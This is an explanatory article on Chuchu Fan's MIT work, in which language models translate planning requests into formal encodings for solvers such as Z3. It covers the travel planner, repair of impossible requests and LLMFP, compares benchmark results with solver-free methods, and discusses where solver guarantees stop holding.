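# Chuchu Fan's work on planning with language models and formal solvers

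## How a language model and a solver divide the work of planning

Chuchu Fan is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she leads the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Chuchu Fan*, she uses rigorous mathematics to design and verify safe autonomous systems. In recent years her group has worked on planning with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a request in ordinary words and write computer code. In the systems described here, the language model writes a formal version of the problem, called the encoding, rather than the plan itself. A separate program, the solver, then either finds a plan that meets every condition in the encoding or shows that no such plan exists.

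The first of the group's two main systems plans trips. Fan built it with Yilun Hao and Yongchao Chen, both graduate students at MIT, and Yang Zhang, a research scientist at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The second system, LLMFP, is meant for planning problems in general. Hao, Zhang and Fan presented it in *Planning Anything with Rigor* (2025). "Anything" and "rigor" are strong claims for a system whose encodings come from a fallible model, and how far they hold depends on what a solver does and does not guarantee.

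Fan's group wrote solvers before it took up language models. It specialized in combinatorial optimization, where many decisions depend on one another and the possible combinations run into the billions. *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*, an MIT News article from April 2025, gives the example of a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasting facilities and three shops that has to meet a 23 percent rise in demand as cheaply as it can. Algorithms for these problems work well, but they are hard to learn and mostly experts use them. Someone first has to state the problem mathematically, and researchers in Fan's lab did this by hand for each expert who brought one. Fan's stated motive was to pass this step to a model: "LLMs could allow nonexperts to use these solving algorithms."

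Hao and colleagues argue that language models and solvers have complementary strengths. Language models are good at interpreting loosely worded requests, but those of 2024 were bad at satisfying many conditions at once, while solvers are good at the second task and bad at the first. Models have since improved a great deal, so the claim about their weakness holds less well now. But a solver can also prove that a request is impossible, which is a reason to use one even with a strong model.

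### A trip that cannot be booked

A traveller needs two nights in another city and transport there and back. For the whole stay, a private room costs $700 and a shared room $400. A taxi costs $300 and a flight $600. She wants a private room and has $900.

| Room | Transport | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Taxi | $1,000 |
| Private | Flight | $1,300 |
| Shared | Taxi | $700 |
| Shared | Flight | $1,000 |

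The open decisions are the variables. Let *p* be 1 for a private room and 0 for a shared one, and let *f* be 1 for a flight and 0 for a taxi. The total cost is then 700 + 300*p* + 300*f*. The constraints are the conditions that the values must meet, which here are *p* = 1 for the private room and 700 + 300*p* + 300*f* ≤ 900 for the budget. With *p* = 1, the cost is 1,000 + 300*f*, which is at least 1,000 whether she flies or takes a taxi. No assignment of values meets every constraint, so the problem is unsatisfiable. A problem is satisfiable if at least one assignment meets every constraint, and that assignment is the plan.

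An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides questions of this kind by checking whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, given the rules of some theory such as arithmetic. The group's travel planner uses Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, describes its default engine as a logical search that calls a separate arithmetic module. For this trip, the search might begin by choosing the taxi. The arithmetic module finds that $1,000 exceeds the $900 budget and returns the conflict, which the search records as a new rule that the private room, taxi and budget cannot go together. The search then tries the flight, which also fails. No options remain, so the answer is "unsat". With only four trips, this is no better than reading the table, but on larger problems one recorded conflict can save the solver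 from trying a huge number of combinations.

Z3 can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. If the prices are fixed, the core here is {private room, budget}. The problem becomes satisfiable if the traveller raises the budget to $1,000, which allows the private room and the taxi, or gives up the private room, which lowers the cheapest trip to $700. The core does not show which change the traveller would prefer, and it does not include the $1,000 figure. In the travel planner, the language model works out that figure from the prices and suggests a change to the user.

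Another way to get the figure is to add an objective, a quantity for the solver to minimize or maximize. If the budget is removed and the private room is still required, the lowest possible cost is $1,000. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves problems of this form. It optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, meaning that the formulas only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. The trip can be written as either an SMT or a MILP problem. Hao and colleagues expect MILP solvers to be faster when everything in the problem is linear, because SMT solvers tend to explore a large logical search space. SMT has the advantage when a request contains many "or" and "if" conditions, which it can express directly. The two methods overlap, since Z3 also uses techniques from integer programming for linear problems in whole numbers,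 according to Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a page of the Z3 guide.

### Sound and complete, up to a point

Hao and colleagues call SMT solvers "sound and complete". Sound means that every answer the solver gives is correct for the encoding, and complete means that it finds a solution whenever the encoding has one. If a solver with both properties finds no solution, none exists for that encoding. Z3's documentation is more cautious, at least about completeness.

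Z3 can return "unknown" as well as "sat" or "unsat". *Z3 API in Python*, a tutorial by de Moura, one of Z3's developers, gives 2^x = 3 as an equation Z3 cannot solve. Z3 returns "unknown" even though the equation has a solution, roughly 1.585. Z3's *Solver Class Reference* shows the same result for x = 2^x, which has no solution. "Unknown" therefore doesn't indicate whether a plan exists, and a planning system that treated it as "unsat" would tell some users that a possible trip is impossible.

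When an encoding multiplies unknown whole numbers by one another, the problem belongs to nonlinear integer arithmetic, which is undecidable. According to Microsoft's Z3 guide, this means no procedure, however well engineered, can be correct and also finish with "sat" or "unsat" on every input. Z3 solves many such problems but will always fail on some. Nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable for polynomials but takes a great deal of computation, and Microsoft warns that Z3 may return "unknown" or run without stopping on these problems too.

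This probably matters little for trips, because a travel planner chooses from finite lists of flights, rooms and restaurants, so a solver could in principle check every combination. The practical limit is time. Even linear integer arithmetic is NP-complete, according to lecture slides from the Z3 project, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Hao and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 minutes per request, and 1.3% of their 1,180 requests, about 15, ended without a plan for that reason. The way the model writes the encoding also affects solving time. If both the number of nights and the nightly price are undecided, the obvious formula multiplies two variables, while a longer formula that lists the possible prices case by case stays linear. Bjørner and colleagues wrote their account partly to help people find encodings that Z3 is more likely to solve, and in these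 systems the language model needs that skill.

A core may include constraints that have nothing to do with the conflict. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for the SMT solver cvc5, warns that a core "is not guaranteed to be minimal". Z3 does not minimize its cores by default either. According to a note from its developers in the C documentation, a setting turns minimization on but takes more computation. Suppose the traveller had also refused to fly. A solver could correctly return {private room, budget, no flight}, since those three cannot all hold. A language model that assumed every constraint in this list contributed to the conflict might then suggest that she agree to fly. That would not help, because the flight is the more expensive option and the private room alone already leaves her too little for the taxi.

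### Where a plan can still go wrong

The solver guarantees that a plan satisfies the encoded problem, which may differ from the traveller's actual trip. According to MIT News, the solver gives the right answer if its inputs are correct, so the plan is correct provided that the encoding and the data match the real problem. Formulation is only one of four places where errors can occur, so the article slightly oversimplifies when it attributes any mistakes in the solution to errors in the formulation.

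The user's request may be wrong or incomplete. If a traveller forgets to mention that she must be home by Sunday evening, the system will plan without that deadline. A solver cannot correct the omission, but a language model might discover it by asking her questions.

The weak point specific to this design is the translation. If the model leaves out the private room, the solver returns "sat" with the shared room and the taxi for $700, just as it would for a correct plan. Translation errors can also make the solver reject a request that can be met. If the model took the room prices as nightly rates, even the shared room and the taxi would come to $1,100, and the core would contain only the budget. The traveller would be told that no trip fits her $900 budget, although one costs $700.

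Implicit constraints, the requirements that nobody states because people take them for granted, are the hardest to translate. MIT News gives the example that a coffee company cannot ship a negative amount of beans. A puzzle in de Moura's tutorial asks for exactly 100 animals for exactly $100, with dogs at $15, cats at $1 and mice at 25 cents, and at least one of each. The only answer is 3 dogs, 41 cats and 56 mice. Without the "at least one" conditions, the solver may return 6 dogs, 112 mice and minus 18 cats, which is a correct solution to the problem as written because it still adds up to 100 animals and $100. LLMFP includes a step in which the language model checks the result for such errors, but the model can make mistakes in that step too.

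How often a language model mistranslates a request depends on the model and the task. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024), from another group, describes a travel planner that translates requests into a symbolic form for a MILP solver. To test the translation, its developers generated requests in ordinary language from known symbolic forms and had the system translate them back. About 91% of the results matched the original exactly. In the other 9% or so, the solver's guarantee applies to a slightly different problem from the one requested, though the itinerary may still be the right one if the error concerns a condition that the best itinerary meets anyway.

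Bad data are a third source of error. If the taxi now costs $350, the plan that fits a $1,000 budget will cost $1,050, even if the solver added up the old prices correctly. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect incorrect or unsafe information in its database.

The last of the four kinds of failure is that the solver reaches its time limit. This failure is the least misleading because the user knows that the solver has not returned a plan.

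The travel paper's introduction claims too much when it describes the method as "guaranteed to generate a plan if it exists". That is true only of the solver, and only when it has enough time and the problem uses a kind of arithmetic it can decide. The conclusion uses the weaker phrase "almost guarantees", next to a pass rate of 93.9%, which is accurate for the system as a whole.

### Earlier ways of dividing the work

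Researchers treated plans as solutions to sets of constraints long before language models existed. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed planning as satisfiability in 1992. Their method takes a problem description written by a person, fixes the number of steps, and creates a true-or-false variable for every action and every fact at each step. Constraints specify what must hold before each action and what changes after it, so any assignment that satisfies them all gives a plan. If there is none, the planner allows one more step and tries again. Here too, a negative answer covers only what the encoding describes, in this case plans of that length.

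LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023, has a language model write part of a planner's input. The input is in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes actions and their rules in one file and a particular problem in another. A person supplies the file of rules, the model writes the problem file from a description in ordinary language, and a conventional planner searches for a plan. The model therefore has less to get wrong than in Fan's later systems, but the method works only where someone has already written the rules.

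Fan's group took a similar approach in 2023 with AutoTAMP, a system for robots by Chen, Jacob Arkin, Zhang, Nicholas Roy and Fan. Its language model translates an instruction into temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, such as reaching one room within ten seconds and staying out of another throughout. A planning algorithm then computes a path that satisfies the formula. Translation can introduce errors, so the model also checks the formula and corrects it if it is malformed or seems to differ from the instruction.

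Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues divided the work differently in 2024. They argued that language models cannot plan on their own but are useful as a source of ideas. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a whole plan, external critics check it, and the model tries again using their objections. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes meets the criteria they check. But the framework is not complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan even if one exists, so repeated rejections do not prove that there is none. On the $900 trip, the model could keep proposing rooms and taxis until someone stopped it, whereas the solver returns "unsat" and a reason.

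One advantage of critics is that people can write and inspect them once for each kind of task, while Fan's systems need a correct new encoding for every request. In *Reliable and Generalizable Real-World Planning with LLM-based Formalized Programming*, an MIT thesis that Fan advised and that covers both of the group's systems, Hao (2025) counts ready-made critics as a drawback because each new kind of task needs new ones. That is fair if a system is meant to handle any kind of planning task, but a company that plans the same kind of trip ten thousand times might well do better to write the critics once.

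## The travel planner: formal constraints from three worked examples

Fan's group tested its travel system mainly on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,225 trip requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, randomly chose places, dates and conditions for each request and had GPT-4 turn them into ordinary sentences. The trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. A planner must pick transport, rooms, restaurants and attractions from a fixed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights.

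A script checks the finished plan. Five of its checks cover what the traveller asked for: budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. Eight more cover implicit constraints, which are common-sense rules the requests do not state, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and staying as many nights as a host requires. The final pass rate is the share of requests answered with a plan that passes every check.

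Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for each request, and the researchers then reset the budgets to match what those plans cost, so that fewer plans would fit. Every request therefore has a solution, so a planner that returns nothing has failed, and the benchmark cannot test whether a system can detect an impossible trip. GPT-4, the best model that Xie and colleagues tried, passed on 0.6% of requests when it had to search the database itself.

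### From a request to Z3

One request is for a five-day trip for three people from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota, from March 3 to March 7, 2022, on a budget of $7,900. The travellers want entire homes that allow parties, and they do not want to drive. In Hao and colleagues' system, the language model first turns such a request into a list of steps in plain English, under nine headings from destination cities to budget. One step for the Atlanta trip requires that none of its three journeys be self-driven.

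The model learns this format from three worked examples in its prompt, including the Atlanta trip. People wrote the steps for that trip and mistakenly had them search for flights on March 16, 17 and 18. This shows that human encodings can be wrong too, although the mistake doesn't affect the matching example code, which reads the dates from a separate record of the request.

The model then translates the steps into Python, again by following examples. For a three-day trip, the prompt shows code that puts the first journey on day 0 and the last on day 2. Given a five-day trip with two destinations, like the Atlanta one, the model wrote:

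`s.add(And(t_dates[0] == 0, t_dates[2] == 4))`

Here `s` is the Z3 solver and `t_dates` holds the days of the three journeys, counted from 0. The line fixes the outward journey on the first day and the return on the fifth. Another line puts the middle journey somewhere in between:

`s.add(And(t_dates[1] > t_dates[0], t_dates[1] < t_dates[2]))`

The rest of the encoding works the same way on a larger scale. It has variables for 15 meals, five attractions and two homes. Each variable is a whole number that points to a row in a list from the database. The code adds up the prices and requires the total to stay within $7,900. It also gives each constraint a label, such as "no self-driving for first transportation", and Z3 returns these labels when it reports an unsatisfiable core.

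The choice of cities happens outside the solver, in an ordinary Python loop. In outline:

```
for each city A in the state:
    for each city B other than A:
        start a new Z3 solver
        fix the destinations as A, then B
        add the other constraints and look for a plan
```

Each run of Z3 checks a single ordered pair of cities. If it returns "unsat" for Minneapolis and then St. Cloud, other pairs may still work, so the system can call the whole trip impossible only after the loop has checked every pair. The language model also writes this loop, and a mistake in it could make the system miss a possible trip even if Z3 worked perfectly. The loop can be long, since a state with 20 cities has 380 ordered pairs, or 6,840 ordered triples for a seven-day trip. To save time, the system starts with cities that have transport from the origin.

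### Results in 2024

Hao and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large. They compared it with models that planned directly and with LLM-Modulo, in which external critics check a model's plans.

| Method | Final pass rate, 180 validation requests | Final pass rate, 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, searching the database itself | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4, given the relevant data | 4.4% | 4.4% |
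| o1-preview, given the relevant data | 10.0% | – |
| LLM-Modulo with o1-preview | 65% | – |
| Solver with Mistral-Large | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| Solver with GPT-4 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Solver with Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| Solver with GPT-4 and a structured summary | 98.9% | 97.0% |

These models are all old now, but the comparison is still informative. OpenAI's o1-preview was the strongest reasoning model of its day, and GPT-4 with a solver beat it by a wide margin, with or without critics. The last row shows a variant in which the model first fills in a fixed form with details such as the origin, dates and budget. The researchers kept it out of their main comparison because the form specifies what the model should look for.

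A request cost $0.74 on average and took 246 seconds, including 167 to write the code and 38 to run Z3. These figures include the time for filling in the form, so they appear to describe the variant in the last row. For comparison, Xie and colleagues paid their students about $0.80 a plan, and each plan took 12 minutes on average.

### The guarantee on a thousand requests

Every test request has a solution, so the results directly test the paper's claim of a guaranteed plan. With Claude 3 Opus, the system returned no plan for 46 requests (4.6%) and a wrong plan for another 15 (1.5%).

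At their overall rate of 1.3%, time-outs would account for about 13 of the 46 missing plans. Most of the others presumably come from the model's code, which can crash or impose contradictory constraints. In one example from the paper, a traveller asked for no shared rooms, and Mistral-Large wrote a constraint requiring a room of the type "not shared room". The database has no such type, so no home could satisfy the constraint and a possible trip came out as impossible.

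The 15 wrong plans are the more worrying failures, because each satisfied the constraints encoded for Z3. But Claude 3 Opus and Z3 produced 954 plans in total, so 98.4% of them were correct by the benchmark's rules. With Mistral-Large, which produced far fewer plans, the figure was still 97.0%. Bad encodings in this system mostly led to no plan at all, which is useful as long as the system reports that it failed, and not that the trip is impossible.

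### Sixteen hours in a taxi

In the plan that Hao and colleagues print for the Atlanta request, the three travellers go everywhere by taxi. They ride 1,821 km to Minneapolis in 16 hours and 26 minutes, continue to St. Cloud, and then return to Atlanta in 17 hours and 19 minutes. The fares come to $3,845, nearly half the budget. The example encoding for this trip has no limit on time spent on the road and no objective, so Z3 can return any plan that satisfies the constraints.

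The last day has a worse problem, because the travellers eat breakfast and lunch in St. Cloud and take the taxi home on the same day. If they left at noon, they would reach Atlanta after five in the morning on March 8, the day after the trip was supposed to end. This could happen because the example code uses the length of a drive as its arrival time, as if every taxi left at midnight, and uses only arrival times to determine where people can eat. A ride of 17 hours and 19 minutes therefore arrives at 17:19, and anyone who arrives after 15:00 has lunch in the city they are leaving. None of the benchmark's eight commonsense checks, as Xie and colleagues describe them, compares travel times with the day's activities, so a plan can satisfy both the encoding and the benchmark and still be impossible to carry out.

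Later work has found similar gaps in how researchers test travel planners. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a route-planning system, points out that benchmarks of this type look up travel times in a table, so a system can score perfectly without producing a route. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on itineraries planned to the minute, with a simulated traveller who gets tired. The models favored plans that were feasible but exhausting. A solver could do better if the encoding minimized or capped hours on the road, but a person or the model has to come up with that requirement.

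### Repairing impossible requests

Hao and colleagues had to write new requests to test what the system does when no plan exists. Their dataset, UnsatChristmas, has 39 impossible requests for trips between ten of the world's most visited cities in Christmas week 2023. It includes conditions that TravelPlanner lacks: non-stop flights, particular airlines and kinds of attraction. In 27 of the 39 requests, more than one condition has to be relaxed before a plan is possible. The researchers also altered 12 TravelPlanner requests to make them impossible.

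Repair starts from the unsatisfiable core. In the paper's example, the core contains the label "invalid flight for transportation 0". The model looks up flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and finds none. It then searches for cities the traveller can reach and suggests one as a new destination. The user can accept, propose something else, or refuse, in which case the model makes another suggestion. Once they agree on a change, the model edits the code and Z3 runs again, which gives either a plan or a new core.

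The experiment used simulated users. One accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. Averaged over these users, the system found a workable change for 78.6% of the UnsatChristmas requests within 10 rounds and for 81.6% within 20. For the 12 altered requests, it found one for 85.0% within 10 rounds and 91.7% within 20. A change counted as workable if the new request had a plan, so these figures don't measure whether a real traveller would have liked it.

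Without the solver, success fell to about 25% on both sets, but that version also had to make all its suggestions in a single round, so the drop doesn't isolate the solver's effect. A more useful comparison is with a version that kept Z3 and the repeated rounds but hid the core, so that the model was told only that the request was impossible. Within 10 rounds, this version repaired 63.7% of UnsatChristmas and 80% of the altered requests. Giving the model the reason for the failure therefore raised success by about 15 percentage points on the first set and 5 on the second, which had only 12 requests.

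The core did not help when users refused to raise their budget. The system repaired 23 of the 39 Christmas requests with it and 24 without it. That makes sense, because a core that identifies the budget as a problem does not show which other change would save enough money.

### How far three examples carry

People did much of the formalization in advance. They wrote the three examples, the nine headings and code for nearly every kind of step, and they adjusted the prompts after seeing mistakes on training requests. For families with young children, for instance, Claude 3 Opus sometimes wrote steps that did not allow children under 10, when it should have ruled out homes with the rule "No children under 10". The researchers added a sentence to the prompt to prevent this.

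To test whether success depended on careful wording, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, including the examples, separately for each of the 180 validation requests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7%. They conclude that the system is not sensitive to wording, which is a little generous given a drop of more than six points, though the result is still far above direct planning. The test doesn't settle the more important question of whether the model needs a human-designed sequence of steps to copy, since the paraphrase printed in the paper keeps the headings, the order of the steps and even the wrong dates for the Atlanta trip.

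Four tasks outside travel are a better test of this. For each task, GPT-4o received one travel example and a few lines about the new problem. The researchers generated 25 scenarios for each task using random numbers.

| Task | Best possible plan found |
|---|---|
| Pick the blocks with the highest total score | 92% |
| Share jobs among three robots to finish soonest | 92% |
| Find the shortest route through ten cities | 100% |
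| Choose warehouse stations and the shortest route between them | 72% |

GPT-4o with search tools but no solver found the best plan in 4% of the block scenarios and in none of the others. So the approach does carry over from trips to quite different problems, but how far is less certain. Only the numbers change within a task, so one correct encoding would work for all 25 scenarios, and the 100 scenarios amount to repeated attempts at four translations. The task descriptions also included help, such as the statement in the robot task that the number of jobs given to a robot cannot be negative, an implicit constraint that a model might otherwise leave out.

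All the failures the paper describes were errors in the model's code. In two block scenarios, the code didn't require the blocks to be different, so Z3 picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly, which was the best answer to the problem as written. Two robot scenarios crashed because the code passed values to a function in the wrong form. In four warehouse scenarios, the code created variables only for the stations to visit but fixed the first and last of them at the starting point, which contradicted the tasks required at those stops. In three more, the code mixed up station numbers and list positions, so Z3 minimized the wrong distances.

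### High scores without a solver

Within a year, a method with no solver had overtaken these results. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a search procedure called Mind Evolution. A language model writes a set of complete plans, and a program scores each one and lists its faults. The model then criticizes, combines and rewrites the plans, with better ones more likely to be kept, until one passes or the search reaches its limit of about 800 candidates. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 95.2% of the 1,000 test requests this way, and using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the remaining requests raised the total to 99.9%. On the validation set, a single attempt by Flash passed only 5.6% of the time.

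The scoring program is a modified version of TravelPlanner's own checking script. It gives the model written feedback on each violated rule, including the commonsense rules that the request leaves out. Adding this feedback raised the validation score from 76.1% to 91.1%. Lee and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the need to formalize the problem, but this is only partly right. The checker is itself a formal statement of what counts as a valid trip, and people had already written it. On the test set, a model also had to extract each traveller's conditions and enter them in the checker's fixed fields. Mind Evolution does avoid a new encoding for each request. A program that checks a finished plan is also usually easier to write than one that finds a plan, so the approach has a real advantage for a single well-defined task.

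Other systems that revise their plans have also scored well. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the validation set with GPT-4o and up to eight rounds of refinement. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50 validation requests, with messages from each of the benchmark's checks as feedback. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, passed only 16% in the same set-up, although it recorded all the represented constraints almost as often (84% against 86%). It struggled mostly with meeting the constraints, which a solver could do instead if the model could write the code for it.

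A model can be trained to follow the checker's rules, so that it needs no checker when it answers. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, rewarded models according to the benchmark's metrics and reached 56.9% on the test set, against 21.2% for GPT-5 without such training. With a similar reward, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to score 62.8%. These models had to search the database themselves, while Mind Evolution received the relevant data, so their scores are not directly comparable with its score. GPT-5's result is more than a year old, and newer models may do much better without this training.

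A high score on TravelPlanner is therefore no longer a reason to use a solver. However, Fan's system got the unstated rules from the worked examples, while Mind Evolution got them from the checker's feedback and the trained models got them from the reward. The later methods lose much of their advantage where no one has written a checker.

The solver's other advantage is that it can prove a request is impossible and return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that conflict. Mind Evolution and LLM-Modulo can only run out of attempts, which does not show that no valid plan exists. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes solvers because users may have to revise an impossible request several times, but such a request has to change whatever the method.

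TravelPlanner contains no impossible requests, so it can't be used to compare the methods on them. A newer travel benchmark, *TREK* (2026), includes such requests and classifies them by cause, such as the route or the budget.

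## LLMFP: one procedure for nine kinds of planning problem

The travel planner depended on worked examples that people had written for trips. In *Planning Anything with Rigor*, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024) tried to do without them. Their system, LLMFP (LLM-based formalized programming), takes a problem description, the relevant data and a question, and the language model builds the encoding from scratch. This is called zero-shot planning because the prompt contains no worked examples from the task.

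Their starting point is that many planning problems are constrained optimization problems, which have a standard form:

minimize *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*(*x*) = 0

*x* stands for the decisions to be made, and *f* is the quantity to minimize, such as cost or the number of steps. The *g* conditions are limits. For example, if a supplier has 150 units of beans, the amount bought minus 150 must be at most zero. The *h* conditions are equations that must hold exactly. A coffee company's problem and a robot's problem can both take this form, so a model that can fill it in should not need examples of either. Fan compared this to how MIT teaches optimization to undergraduates. "We don't teach them just one domain. We teach them the methodology," she told MIT News.

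### The coffee problem in five stages

The main worked example is the coffee company mentioned earlier, which has these costs per unit:

| | Roastery 1 | Roastery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beans from supplier 1 (has 150) | 5 | 4 |
| Beans from supplier 2 (has 50) | 6 | 3 |
| Beans from supplier 3 (has 100) | 2 | 7 |
| Roasting light coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Roasting dark coffee | 5 | 6 |
| Shipping to café 1 | 5 | 4 |
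| Shipping to café 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shipping to café 3 | 6 | 2 |

The cafés need 20, 30 and 40 units of light coffee and 20, 20 and 100 units of dark. One test question is what happens if demand at café 2 rises by 29%.

In the first stage, called the definer, the language model lists the goal, the decisions and the constraints in ordinary language. The model is prompted to consider how each pair of decisions is related. This is meant to bring out implicit constraints, for example that a roastery cannot roast more beans than it receives.

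The second stage, the formulator, turns the list into a form with six fields for each variable, including its name, the data it depends on and the conditions it must meet. It also incorporates the question. For the 29% rise, GPT-4o multiplied café 2's demand by 1.29 and rounded up to get 39 units of light coffee and 26 of dark.

The code generator then writes a Python program for Z3. One of its constraints, in simplified form, is:

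`beans_received[r] == light_roasted[r] + dark_roasted[r]`

If the program crashes, the model rewrites it, up to five times. Once Z3 returns an answer, the result formatter puts it into a fixed layout and comments on whether it meets the constraints and makes sense. In the last stage, self-assessment, the model rates the work of the first three stages. If it finds a mistake in one, it rewrites that stage's output and the process continues from there, for at most five rounds.

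LLMFP with GPT-4o found the cheapest plan for the 29% rise, at a cost of 2,612. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had to write a plan directly, produced one that used the same beans but divided the roasting badly and cost 2,767. GPT-4o on its own did much worse. Its plan left café 3 short by 20 units of dark coffee, and it reported a total cost of 2,150, although the beans and roasting alone cost 2,460.

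The formatter made a mistake even in LLMFP's successful run. It wrote that café 2's demand for light coffee was not met, because the café needed 30 units and received 39. The new demand was 39, and 39 units would also have met the old demand. The mistake did no harm because self-assessment still passed the plan, but it shows how unreliable the model's checks can be.

### Coffee without beans

With the original demand, the cheapest plan costs 2,470. Roastery 1 buys 90 units from supplier 3 and serves cafés 1 and 2. Roastery 2 buys 50 units from supplier 2 and 90 from supplier 1, and serves café 3. Beans cost 690, roasting 1,150 and shipping 630. If café 1's demand for light coffee rises by 23%, from 20 units to 25 after rounding up, the extra five units cost 10 each, which raises the total to 2,520.

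If the model omits the constraint that a roastery can roast only the beans it receives, the solver returns a plan that buys no beans and costs 1,780. If the model instead omits the constraint that a roastery can ship only what it has roasted, the plan includes no buying or roasting. Its only cost is shipping, always from the cheaper roastery, and the total drops to 590. Both plans are optimal under the constraints the solver was given, but those constraints don't fully describe the coffee task. Hao and colleagues name these two omissions as a major cause of failure on that task.

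Omitting the constraint that amounts cannot be negative is worse, because then there is no cheapest plan. Roastery 2 could send café 3 a thousand extra units of dark coffee while roastery 1 sends it minus a thousand. The café's total stays the same, but each unit switched saves 3 on roasting and shipping and 1 on beans from supplier 1, so the cost can fall without limit.

This mistake is easier to make with some solvers than others. Integers in Z3 can be negative unless the code forbids it, so GPT-4o's program had to constrain every variable to be non-negative. Hao and colleagues also print a version for Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. That version safely omits this constraint, since Gurobi's variables are non-negative by default.

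### Four blocks in ten steps

Other problems need a sequence of actions. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm must rearrange a stack of four blocks, with b on c, c on d, d on a, and a on the table. The goal is to have a on c and d on a. The arm can hold one block at a time, and picking up a block and putting it down count as separate actions.

LLMFP encodes such problems much as Kautz and Selman did in 1992. For picking up block a at step *t*, the encoding would include a rule like this:

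```
if the arm picks up a at step t:
    at step t:      a is clear, a is on the table, the arm is empty
    at step t + 1:  the arm holds a, a is no longer on the table
```

The solver can try one plan length at a time, ruling out every plan of fewer than 10 steps before it finds one of 10. In that plan, the arm puts b, c and d on the table in turn, which takes six actions. It then picks up a, stacks it on c, picks up d and stacks it on a. No shorter plan can work, because b, c and a must each move once, d must move twice, and every move takes two actions. A correct encoding therefore gives the shortest plan without a separate instruction to minimize length.

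Hao and colleagues leave out the definer for problems of this type. They reason that the description must state what each action requires and changes, which leaves no implicit constraints to find. This isn't quite right, because two kinds of unstated facts still matter.

One kind is the facts that an action doesn't change. If the encoding covers only the changes, the solver may rearrange the other blocks without using any actions while the arm handles b. To prevent this, the researchers supply a helper function, `update_data`, which carries unchanged facts from one step to the next.

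The other kind is everything that is false at the start. The block problem states that d is on a, but not that a is not on c. If the code doesn't set "a is on c" to false, the solver can set it to true, and the goal is then met before the arm moves. Leaving out these facts was a major cause of failure on the block problems, so a version of the definer might have helped here too.

### Results on nine tasks

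The researchers tested LLMFP on nine tasks with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five tasks require a single set of decisions: running the coffee company, assigning workers to shifts, choosing which plants to close, dividing jobs among three robots, and picking the stations a warehouse robot should visit. The other four require a sequence of actions: stacking blocks, stacking the same blocks under nonsense names, preparing a movie with snacks, and carrying balls between rooms with robot grippers.

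The measure is the optimal rate, the share of queries for which a method produces a best possible plan, not just a valid one. In the four baselines, the language model wrote a plan directly, wrote a plan after step-by-step reasoning, wrote Python code using any tool, or wrote Python code using Z3. All four received the same description, data and helper functions as LLMFP. The table compares LLMFP with two of them.

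| Task | Queries | o1-preview, direct plan | Claude, Z3 code in one go | LLMFP with GPT-4o | LLMFP with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 266 | 25.9% | 75.6% | 64.7% | 80.5% |
| Workforce | 231 | 47.6% | 36.8% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Facility (closing plants) | 165 | 4.8% | 49.7% | 70.7% | 48.2% |
| Task Allocation | 50 | 4.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Warehouse | 50 | 66.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% |
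| Blocksworld | 602 | 88.4% | 0% | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 602 | 31.9% | 0% | 77.7% | 98.0% |
| Movie | 21 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper | 25 | 52.0% | 0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Average of the nine tasks | | 46.7% | 34.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The abstract gives slightly higher averages for LLMFP, 83.7% and 86.8%, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The figures in MIT News are more misleading. They are 85% for LLMFP and 39% for the best baseline, but o1-preview averaged 46.7%. In the abstract, LLMFP leads o1-preview by 37.6 points with one model and 40.7 with the other, an average of 39, so MIT News probably reported the lead as the baseline's score.

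On the five single-decision tasks, Claude averaged 62.4% when it wrote Z3 code in one go and 80.7% with LLMFP, though the one-go code did slightly better on Facility. So with a model that was good at Z3, much of the benefit came from simply using a solver. GPT-4o depended far more on LLMFP's stages, since its one-go Z3 code averaged only 2.7% on these tasks. On the tasks with sequences of actions, one-go Z3 code almost never worked with either model.

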